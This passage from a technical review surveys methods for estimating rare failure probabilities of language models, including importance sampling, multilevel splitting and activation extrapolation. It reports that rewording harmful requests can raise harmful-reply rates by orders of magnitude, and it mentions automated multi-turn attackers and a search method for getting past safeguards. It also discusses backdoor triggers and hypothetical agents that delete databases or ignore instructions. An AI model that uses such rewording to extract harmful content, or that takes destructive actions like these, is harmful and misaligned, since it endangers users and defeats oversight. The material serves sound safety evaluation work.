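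The second, switching, samples the first few tokens from the variant and the rest from the original model, so every token after the switch has a ratio of exactly 1. If the switch comes after 20 tokens, the weight of a 1,000-token reply is the product of only 20 ratios, and with a σ of 0.1 the effective sample size would be 82% of the actual one. This helps if the opening words largely determine whether the rest of the reply is harmful, as they often do when the alternative is a refusal. It would help less with a harmful detail that could appear anywhere in a long answer.

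Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose the size of the shift, the mixing share and the switching point. They sampled replies to 10% of the requests under random settings and picked the setting that gave the harmful replies the highest weighted likelihood. They then used that setting for every request.

### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to produce matching estimates, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, a tester who drew 500 samples directly would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

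The reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per request, which is too few to check individual estimates near 10⁻⁴. Even a request with ten harmful replies has a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. The comparison also left out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful reply, so only about 56 of the 313 requests remained for Olmo-3-7B, the safest model. This exclusion biases the remaining reference values upward. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply in 10,000 samples, and if it does, its reference value is at least 10⁻⁴, or ten times the true probability. The agreement across many requests is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for probabilities of 10⁻³ and above, but much weaker evidence below 10⁻⁴.

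Importance sampling also worked for two faults that can occur in answers to innocent questions: flattering agreement with the user and invented facts. On 20 leading questions for each fault, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattering agreement, which was rarer.

### Rewording the request

The estimates took less compute, which made it practical to compare many versions of each request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without asking it to get around any safeguard. The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original wording and 0.28 for the most harmful paraphrase.

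Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the increase, so it was checked by direct sampling. For each of 100 requests, 100 replies were drawn to the original and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The high estimates are therefore largely real, but the very low ones are less certain. One estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², and a value that small could also mean that the proposal missed the ways the original model would give a harmful reply.

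Some paraphrases also changed the meaning of the request. In one original request, a customer admits wanting to trick a shop into giving a refund, but the paraphrase doesn't mention the trick. A model may have better reasons to answer the paraphrase.

Because of the sensitivity to wording, a tester learns little about a topic from an estimate for one phrasing. If 26 wordings are equally common, and one has a probability of 0.28 while the others are near 10⁻⁷, the average is about 0.01. Estimating the original wording's probability more precisely would not bring the tester closer to that average.

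### Forecasts for new requests

A collection of estimates can still help predict the worst case among new requests. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluated requests whose elicitation probability is at most τ. If n new requests come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a probability above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of the evaluated requests have an elicitation probability above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests does too.

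Angell and colleagues randomly selected 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to make forecasts and used the rest to test them. The forecasts were close to the measured values, but the random split put versions of almost every request in both sets. Keeping all 25 versions of each request in the same set would have been a harder test. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any τ above the highest value observed, so forecasting beyond that point requires extrapolation.

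### Iterative Unalignment

Angell and colleagues need harmful replies to tune their proposal, but none are available for an event with probability 10⁻⁸. Yang and colleagues designed Iterative Unalignment for this situation. Their proposal is a copy of the original model with slightly altered weights. A single change to the weights shifts every token's probability by an amount that depends on the preceding text, so this proposal is more flexible than one that adds the same shift everywhere.

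Training the copy requires a signal before the first failure appears. Suppose the failure is that GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 120 million weights, produces the token "Thumbnail" within ten tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time". This has a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁸, so sampled outputs will almost never contain the token. But the model still computes a probability for it at every step. The surrogate is the average logarithm of these probabilities, and training can increase it even when no sampled output contains the token.

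Increasing the surrogate alone would make the copy produce the token in a few stereotyped ways and neglect the ways in which the original model would have produced it. Training therefore also penalizes the copy for differing from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities at each step. The effective sample size controls how strong this penalty is:

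1. Sample a batch of 128 outputs from the current copy and calculate their weights.
2. While fewer than 10% of the outputs show the event, calculate the effective sample size of the whole batch as a share of the batch. After that, calculate it for the outputs with the event only, as a share of their number.
3. If the share is below its target (0.5% for the whole batch, 10% for outputs with the event), strengthen the penalty. If it is above the target, weaken the penalty.
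4. Adjust the copy's weights to increase the surrogate minus the penalty, and repeat.

After 300 rounds, training stops and the tester draws new outputs from the finished copy for the estimate.

The variance formula in the paper shows why both parts matter. Let r be the share of the copy's outputs that show the event, and let e be the effective sample size of those outputs as a share of their number. The number of outputs needed for a relative error of 10% is then

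100 × (1/e − r)/r.

For r = 0.3 and e = 0.1, this is about 3,200, compared with about 230 if the weights were even (e = 1). The event's original probability does not appear in the formula, so a rarer event needs more samples only if a good proposal for it is harder to find. As with any proposal, though, e cannot be used to detect ways of producing the event that the copy has missed.

### Results on 319 events

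Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion weights. In 246 of the events, a chosen token appeared in a short continuation of a story prompt (10, 30 or 50 tokens for GPT-2 and 10 for Gemma-2). The rarest had probabilities of about 10⁻⁹. Ten events required three tokens to appear, either in a set order or in any order. In the other 63, a simple classifier that adds up a score for each token rated the text as profane.

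They measured how many samples a method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference value. Direct sampling needs about 3/p samples for this, because the main risk is seeing no event at all. For GPT-2 Small, the results include:

| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Samples from the proposal | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
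| One token, 10-token output (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| One token, 50-token output (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and" in order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times slower) |

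On GPT-2, the average saving for single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ was more than 800-fold at every level of accuracy that Yang and colleagues plotted. In the first row of the table, the whole procedure took under four minutes on one graphics processor, compared with more than four and a half days for direct sampling. Almost all of that time went into training, so the method is wasteful for common events.

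The gains were smaller on the larger model. Gemma-2 needed 1,445 samples, compared with 349 for GPT-2. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because Gemma-2's vocabulary is five times as large.

Two other methods did much worse on the same kind of event. A standard form of the cross-entropy method, which also adjusts the model's weights, made three events at most about nine times as common, while Iterative Unalignment can make a one-in-a-million event appear in a third of outputs. A method from Dorman and colleagues repeatedly regenerates the end of an output and favors higher-scoring versions. It gave good estimates for two events with probabilities above 10⁻⁵, but never produced any of the three events with probabilities below 2 × 10⁻⁶, even with 38% more computing time.

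### Where the reference values came from

Direct sampling is too slow to provide reference values near 10⁻⁹. For each output, Yang and colleagues added up the probabilities the model assigned to the chosen token at each step, stopping if the token appeared. The average of this sum over ordinary outputs is exactly the probability of the event, and every output contributes to it, even if the token never appears. With about a million outputs, the standard error for the rarest GPT-2 event in the 50-token tests was 0.74%.

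This makes the token events an unusually rigorous test, but also an artificial one, because their probabilities can be estimated without importance sampling. At the precision just given, about 5,600 ordinary outputs would reduce the error for that event to 10% without any training, whereas the proposal's training alone used 38,400 outputs. Yang and colleagues deliberately left this shortcut out of their method because most events don't have one. For example, a judge can determine whether a finished reply is harmful, but no single number inside the model gives the chance that the next token will make it harmful.

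The reference values for the profanity events had to come from direct sampling. The rarest event had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative standard error of 18%.

### Comparing the two methods

| | Angell and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Example failures | Needed to tune the proposal | Not needed, but the event needs a surrogate |
| Reference values | 10,000 direct samples, reliable to about 10⁻³ | Token probabilities, reliable to about 10⁻⁹ |
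| Models | Five chat models, mostly with 1 to 8 billion weights | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, 0.12 and 2.6 billion weights |
| Events | Harmful, flattering or invented replies | Chosen tokens, profanity scores |

Angell and colleagues tested their method on behavior that matters, but only at probabilities where direct sampling is still practical. The tests of Iterative Unalignment reached probabilities at least a hundred thousand times smaller, using events of no practical importance. Neither study shows that importance sampling can estimate a 10⁻⁸ chance of a harmful reply.

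Both methods require access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator who can only send queries cannot use them. They also tie the proposal to one definition of the event, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) warn that proposal-based methods may fail if that definition later changes. Their paper, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead copies promising partial replies from the original model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also amplifies the failure but then extrapolates back to the original model.

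### From tokens to agent actions

Yang and colleagues motivate their work with the example of agents that delete a database or make an irreversible payment. Token events share some features with these failures. A token can appear at many positions and after many beginnings, so a proposal has to cover many routes to the same event. Some harmful actions also require a recognizable command, such as one that deletes files, and the probability of that command could serve as a surrogate for the probability of the action.

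The resemblance is weaker in three respects, the first of which is the surrogate. For a token event, the surrogate is built from the same probabilities that determine the event. A delete command, however, is harmful only in some situations, so its probability is an imperfect surrogate for harm. In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained to produce the token "connect" for events that also required other tokens or allowed alternatives to "connect". The error grew as the event differed more from what the surrogate measured.

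A poor surrogate can also produce an underestimate that looks reliable. Suppose an agent deletes an important database once in a million runs. Nine in ten of these deletions happen because it confuses two file names, and the rest because it ignores an instruction. Training on the delete command might produce a proposal that ignores the instruction in half of its runs and confuses the names in one run in 1,000. There is then a 90% chance that every failure in 100 runs comes from ignoring the instruction. In that case, the estimate would be about 10⁻⁷, which is ten times too low. The failures would have similar weights, so the effective sample size would not reveal the error.

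Agents can also produce much longer outputs than the ones in these tests. The longest test output was 50 tokens, and an agent may write 20,000 in one run. By the formula for weight degeneracy, keeping the effective sample size at 10% of the actual sample size over 20,000 tokens requires a σ of about 0.01, so the ratios could vary by only about 1% per token. Angell and colleagues point out that importance sampling extends to models that reason before they answer and to conversations with a simulated user. The formulas remain correct in these settings, and the simulated user's words don't change the weight if the same simulator supplies them under both distributions. But every token of the model's reasoning adds a factor to the weight, even if the judge reads only the final answer.

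Finally, an agent may need to make several unlikely choices in a row before it causes harm. The three-token events are the closest test of this. For the rarest of them, the savings fell to between 11-fold and 35-fold, though these events were also more common than the single tokens.

If a method fails on token events, there is therefore good reason to doubt that it will work for agents, but success is only weak evidence that it will. A more promising design might change the agent's behavior only at the few points where it chooses an action, as Feng and colleagues intervened only at critical moments of a simulated drive. All other tokens would then have a ratio of 1. The tester would still need to know which choices can lead to harm, and would need a set of realistic failures with known probabilities to check the estimates against.

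## Multilevel splitting and subset simulation

Multilevel splitting estimates how often a run comes somewhat close to failure, then how often such a run comes closer still, and so on until failure, and multiplies the results. This avoids two problems with importance sampling, which requires a proposal with known probabilities and has weights that become uneven as inputs and outputs get longer. Kahn and Harris published the idea in 1951 for calculations about particle transmission. In 2001, Au and Beck introduced a version for engineering called subset simulation.

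### A small probability as a product

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) explains the principle with coin flips. The chance of 30 heads in a row is about 10⁻⁹, which is too small to measure by waiting for it to happen. But it is the product of 30 factors, each the chance of another head when every flip so far has been heads. Each factor is one half, which takes only a few hundred flips to measure.

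To do the same for a model, the tester needs a score s(x) that is higher the closer input x comes to causing a failure. With rising levels L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ, where a score of Lₖ means failure,

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

This factorization is exact because any input that reaches one level has also reached every lower one. If there are nine levels and each factor is 0.1, their product is 10⁻⁹. It is hard to draw inputs that are already above a high level, since random draws almost never are.

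### The adaptive algorithm

The algorithm gets these inputs by copying and modifying the ones it has. It also chooses the levels as it goes.

1. Draw N inputs, called particles, from the original distribution. Run the model on each and score it.
2. Set the level at the score that the best-scoring 10% reach.
3. Discard the other 90%.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are N particles again.
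5. Move each copy by a Markov chain, a series of random steps that each depend only on the current position. Each step proposes a small change and runs the model on the changed input. If the new score is below the level, the copy stays where it was. If the new input is less probable than the old one under the original distribution, say half as probable, the algorithm accepts it only half the time.
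6. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of the particles are failures. The estimate is 0.1 for each completed level, multiplied by the share of the final particles that are failures.

In the earlier example, the input is a normally distributed number and the model fails when it exceeds 5. With the number itself as the score, the levels are about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. About 29% of the last population exceeds 5, so the estimate is 10⁻⁶ × 0.29 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is correct.

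### Error and cost

If the particles at each level were independent draws, each estimated factor of 0.1 would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N. Over K levels these variances roughly add up, so

relative error ≈ √(9K/N).

For p = 10⁻⁹ and 1,000 particles, the relative standard error is √(81/1,000), or 28%. Direct sampling would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ runs for the same precision.

The formula assumes ideal mixing, meaning the moved copies are as varied as fresh draws. In practice, copies start out identical and take many moves to diverge, and nearly every move requires another run of the model. The table shows the runs needed for a 10% relative error, first with ideal mixing at one run per particle and then with 100 moves per copy, assuming 100 are enough.

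| Failure probability | Levels | Ideal mixing | 100 moves per copy | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 14,400 | 1.1 million | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 32,400 | 2.7 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 72,900 | 6.5 million | 100 billion |

At 10⁻⁴, splitting with 100 moves saves nothing. At 10⁻⁹ and one cent per run, it costs $65,000 instead of $1 billion.

The original subset simulation needs fewer runs per level. Each of 100 survivors is the first position in a chain of ten, and every position counts as a particle, so a population of 1,000 takes only 900 new runs. But neighboring positions in a chain are similar, so the error is larger than the formula gives.

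### Image classifiers under random changes

Webb and colleagues applied splitting to neural networks. For an image classifier, they treat all changes to one image that alter no pixel by more than ε as equally likely, and the event is a change in the classification. The score is the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of the original class, so it rises to zero as the classifier approaches a mistake.

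The first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exhaustive tools had already shown that 172 of its 500 properties could be violated. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves per copy, splitting found violations of all 172 and of none of the other 328. Direct sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took three seconds. The two methods agreed closely on violations common enough to measure directly, which were those with probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

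Splitting also agreed with direct sampling on larger image classifiers. On two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the comparison used up to 5 × 10⁹ direct samples. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many pixel values as MNIST images, and the copies needed more moves to reach the same accuracy. For the largest network, which had about two million weights, the comparison used five million direct samples, enough to measure a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ to within 10%.

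Webb and colleagues then tracked the failure probability of a classifier during training meant to protect it against changes of up to ε = 0.1. The probability also fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 rounds. They estimated probabilities as low as e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which are too small to check directly.

They suggest that gradients could reduce the number of moves, since a gradient shows which small changes raise the score fastest. Parulekar and Liu use gradients this way to split in a language model's activation space.

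### When the score is flat or misleading

Suppose a model fails only when a request contains one particular six-digit code. If codes are chosen at random, the failure probability p is 10⁻⁶. Splitting would work well if the tester could see how many leading digits are correct. One code in ten has the right first digit, one in ten of those has the right second digit, and so on, so splitting would reach the failure in six levels.

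If the tester sees only whether the model failed, every wrong code has the same score, so there is no best-scoring 10%. A program that keeps all tied particles never gets past the first level, and its moves amount to slow direct sampling. A program that breaks ties at random and still multiplies by 0.1 at each level is worse, because after nine levels it would put p below 10⁻⁹ although it has only discarded codes at random.

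A backdoor (a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model) could behave like the six-digit code. Splitting would work only if something measurable, perhaps an activation, increased as the input got closer to the trigger.

A graded score also has to change gradually as the input changes. In the SHA-256 example, the number of leading zeros in the hash is a graded score, but changing one character of the input produces an unrelated hash. Once the particles' hashes have 20 leading zeros, a proposed move has about a one-in-a-million chance of keeping them. After 1,000 proposed moves each, 99.9% of the copies would still be where they started.

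A score can also lead splitting toward one failure region and away from another. If the model that fails above 5 also fails below −4, and the score equals the input, splitting discards everything below 1.28 at the first level and misses the second region, just as importance sampling did. With 1,000 particles, there is a 97% chance that no input below −4 ever appears.

### Language models with random prompts

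Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change to a pixel. Eshra and colleagues therefore generate each prompt from 200 normally distributed numbers, which a fixed formula based on a small language model turns into 40 tokens. The Markov chain can then make small changes to the numbers instead of editing words. The score is the length of the reply, and a reply of 20,000 tokens or more counts as a failure.

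For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final population reached 20,000 tokens. The 3,700 runs therefore give an estimate of 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would produce about one failure on average.

Eshra and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these cases cover. They note that ties, such as replies of equal length, can bias the estimate and that their program doesn't correct for this. Their prompts are strings of mostly unrelated tokens, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. Generating the prompts with a different model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100.

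### Regenerating the end of a reply

With the prompt fixed, the Markov chain can move through possible replies. Dorman and colleagues use this approach to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read, using a standard readability formula as the score. At each step, they cut a reply at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. They replace sharp levels with ten increasingly strong preferences for high scores and combine the samples by reweighting.

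The experiment generated about 400 million tokens with this method and the same number by direct sampling. The method estimated probabilities for text several orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could measure. Much of the extreme text was repetitive, and one reply repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times.

Doubling the number of moves changed some estimates for the rarest text by nearly their full value, and Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude. They discarded samples that failed a standard convergence test and capped the readability score at 15, partly because extremely high-scoring replies could trap the chain. They warn that an event without a graded score needs a smooth substitute that correlates well with it. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method never produced the rarest token events.

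### Weighted Ensemble

Two copies of the same partial reply will usually diverge as the model continues them. Liu and colleagues use this divergence in Weighted Ensemble, a form of splitting that doesn't need a Markov chain.

1. Start N empty replies, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every reply by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial replies into bins according to how likely they seem to end in failure.
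4. Give each bin about the same number of places. Fill them by copying the bin's members at random in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial replies look dangerous. Their copies fill 500 of the 1,000 places and have a total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The other 990 replies share the remaining 500 places and a total weight of 0.99. Each dangerous-looking copy that becomes a harmful reply adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate.

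Copying never changes the total weight of a bin, so the estimate is correct on average however the tester chooses the bins. Bad bins only make it less precise, but they can make it less precise than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model continued one prompt with toxic text, using 14,336 samples per run:

| How the bins were chosen | Direct samples needed to match one sample |
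|---|---|
| By activations early on, then by toxicity score (best version shown) | 2.16 |
| By toxicity score throughout | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

The toxicity of the opening words is a poor predictor of how the story will end. The model's activations appear to contain more information about the ending, which explains why using them early on helps.

Even the best version in the table had a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ when estimating a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The average of its runs came within 4% of the reference value, but this close agreement is partly luck, because the reference comes from only about 13 toxic stories among a million direct samples and has a standard error of 28%.

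On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the reported probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which direct sampling can measure easily. For the disinformation request, the estimates varied from run to run by 0.52 percentage points. Direct sampling with the same number of replies (1,024) would have varied by about 0.50 percentage points.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability for another story prompt from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. One version of Weighted Ensemble gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ from its existing samples. Two importance sampling methods gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, because their proposals had concentrated on the original event.

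### Learning the score from examples

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) builds the score from examples of failures and successes. A neural network turns each example into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close a new input lies to the failures. On MNIST images with random changes, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a standard version of subset simulation, which overestimated p by a factor of 2.4. But the average failure probability was 0.4%, which direct sampling can measure to within 10% in 25,000 runs.

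Wang and colleagues also estimated how often attackers get harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B. An automated attacker rewrote its requests over 20 turns, and its success rate per turn was 5% to 25%. They multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among users. With one attacker per 1,000 users, the result is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. This result is small mainly because attackers are assumed to be rare, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find a rare failure of the model itself.

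The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The method required a correction measured on labeled attacks. When Wang and colleagues applied the same correction to a different kind of attack, the error rose to about 42%, and it fell to 2.9% after they measured the correction again. The score that had worked well on MNIST had an average error of 57% on the language model. A tester who has never seen the failure would have no examples for building the score or the correction.

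### Guarantees when the copies mix poorly

If the tester fixes the levels in advance and the moves preserve the original distribution above each level, the splitting estimate is correct on average, even if the copies barely move. When the algorithm chooses the levels itself, Webb and colleagues note that this result requires perfect sampling at every level and a score without ties. Wang and colleagues report that adaptive levels introduce a bias of order 1/N.

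Being correct on average is as weak a guarantee here as in importance sampling. The model in the earlier example fails above 5 and below −4. If the algorithm now gives every failure the top score, then in 97% of runs with 1,000 particles, no particle starts below −4 and the estimate is about 110 times too low. In the other 3%, a particle starts there, its copies survive every level and take over the population, and the estimate is about 10⁻³, or 30 times too high.

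The error formula is invalid when the particles mix poorly. If 1,000 particles are barely altered copies of five ancestors, they contain little more information than five particles, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be far too narrow.

Wang and colleagues prove that, at whatever level the tester stops, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true probability. The proof assumes that each level's estimated share is, on average, no higher than the true share, which poor mixing can violate. Even when this assumption holds, the bound only limits overestimates. It supports the claim that the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate, but a safety case requires an upper limit.

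Testers can check for poor mixing by adding moves and by repeating the whole procedure. Webb and colleagues found that their estimates settled as they added moves, and that rarer events needed more moves. Disagreement between independent runs is a clear warning, but runs can agree because they all missed the same region. The initial draws give an upper bound without assumptions about the score or mixing. If 40 runs start with 1,000 particles each and none of those 40,000 inputs causes a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on p of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence.

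## Estimating rare outputs from a model's activations

Importance sampling and splitting give a positive estimate only if at least one run ends in failure. A tester who cannot produce a failure can still record the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate what share of that distribution would cause the failure. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation. They compared it with searches for failing inputs on a benchmark of events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹.

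### The benchmark

The event occurs when a small language model gives its highest next-token score to one particular token, the target. Only the input is random. Every input has the same number of tokens, each drawn independently of the others. The eight input distributions include random hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and sequences of random Python tokens that end in a colon.

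The three models are transformers, the standard design for language models, and have 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and its activations at each token position are lists of 512 numbers. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton randomly chose 256 targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

Each method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model per target. With that budget, direct sampling has a 0.7% chance of producing a target of probability 10⁻⁷ even once. The reference values came from 2³² (4.3 billion) direct samples, which is practical only because the models are tiny.

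Even 4.3 billion samples give imprecise reference values for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about 4.3 times, which gives its reference value a standard error of 48%. The error falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. For the 1-layer model, nearly a quarter of the targets appeared fewer than 20 times.

Choosing targets by their measured probability also biases the lowest reference values upward. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of appearing five times or more. If it does, it qualifies for the benchmark with a reference value more than twice its true probability.

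### Two searches over inputs

Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to the input.

**Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** adjusts the token probabilities at each input position separately. It uses gradients to approximate how much each possible token at that position would raise the target's logit, on average over the rest of the input. If the average increase is s, it multiplies the token's original probability by e^(s/T), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller T moves the proposal further from the original distribution. At T = 1, a token that raises the logit by 2 becomes about seven times as likely relative to a token with no effect.

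ITGIS misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens. Suppose the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, and all tokens are equally common. No token at either position gives a higher logit on average than any other, so the method leaves the sampling distribution at both positions unchanged.

**Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** scores the whole input at once. Its proposal is

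Q(x) ∝ D(x) · e^(target's logit on x / T).

No program can draw from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to choose a promising replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to Q(x) in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

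### Two extrapolations from activations

**Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)** is a simple baseline. For each sampled input, it records the target's logit minus the highest logit, then fits a normal distribution to these differences. The estimate is the probability that this distribution assigns to values of zero or more.

Suppose the differences have a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 4. Zero is then five standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the standard deviation were 4.4, the estimate would be almost ten times as high. With 65,536 samples, the standard deviation is accurate to about 0.3%. The larger uncertainty is the shape of the distribution. If it were normal, the expected number of samples above zero would be only about 0.02, so the sample contains almost no evidence about the distribution's shape in that region, which determines the answer.

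**Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** works with the activations that the model converts into logits in its final step:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record these activations.
2. Whiten them, which means applying a linear transformation that makes the 512 coordinates uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1.
3. Find the shortest vector in this space that makes the model output the target. If the activations followed a normal distribution, this would be the most probable way to produce the target.
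4. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine the a from every input with the b from every input. The estimate is the share of these combinations that produce the target.

Suppose three inputs give a = 1, 2, 3 and b = 2, 5, 2, and the model outputs the target when a + b is at least 8. The actual sums are 3, 7 and 5, so direct sampling gives zero. QLD combines every a with every b, and only one of the nine sums, 3 + 5, reaches 8, so its estimate is 1/9.

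In the same way, 65,536 samples give 4.3 billion combinations. The program can count the combinations that produce the target without checking each one. For a given b, the values of a that produce the target are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so the program can sort the a values once and then count how many satisfy the inequalities for each b.

QLD works best when a and b contribute about equally to the event. If the event requires a one-in-30,000 value of each, a sample of 65,536 probably contains both, and combining them lets QLD estimate a probability near 10⁻⁹. If the event instead requires a one-in-a-billion value of b alone, the sample won't contain one, and recombining the sampled values can't produce one.

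### Uncorrelated parts that are not independent

Combining every a with every b is valid only if the two parts are independent. Whitening makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker property.

Suppose a and b are each nonzero on one input in 1,000. A nonzero value is equally likely to be 5 or −5, and the model fails when both a and b are 5.

| When a and b are nonzero | True failure probability | QLD estimate with unlimited samples |
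|---|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Always on the same inputs, with independent signs | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The correlation is zero in both rows, and each part equals 5 on one input in 2,000. QLD uses only the separate distributions of a and b, so it gives the same estimate for a model that never fails and one that fails 1,000 times as often as estimated. In the second row, 65,536 ordinary inputs would include about 16 failures, which would expose the error. If the nonzero values were much rarer, a sample of that size might include no failures.

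Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mostly overestimates probabilities on the benchmark, as in the first row, and that the error is largest for the rarest targets. They attribute this to extreme values in the models' activations, which can remain dependent on each other after whitening.

### Scoring the estimates

Because relative error is what matters for rare events, Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

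loss = r − ln(r) − 1.

The loss is zero for an exact answer. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. For estimates 100 times too low and too high, the losses are 94 and 3.6. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the true probability minimizes the expected loss by reporting the probability's expected value.

An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the input searches often return zero. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton transform each method's estimate x into

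a·xᶜ + b,

where the constants a, b and c minimize the loss against known reference values. They leave out each target in turn when fitting the constants that they apply to it. An estimate of zero becomes b. The transformation also removes any constant bias, since a method that is always 50 times too high gets an a of 1/50.

Someone testing a real model has no reference values to fit the estimates to. The calibrated loss therefore measures how well a method separates more common targets from rarer ones, but it is a poor measure of how accurate the raw estimates are.

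On this measure, both input searches did better than QLD, which did better than GLD. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the research, reports that ITGIS did better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. GLD was barely better than using the same well-chosen number for every target. Direct sampling would score about the same as that constant, since calibration turns all its zero estimates into b.

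### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu replaced the calibration with a new loss, called Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which compares the raw estimates with the reference values. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q^(α−2) · ∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from q to p.

The integral adds up the distance from the true probability at each point between it and the estimate. Dividing by (t + ε)^α penalizes underestimates more than overestimates of the same size. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p = 0, and the factor in front of the integral makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of p to q.

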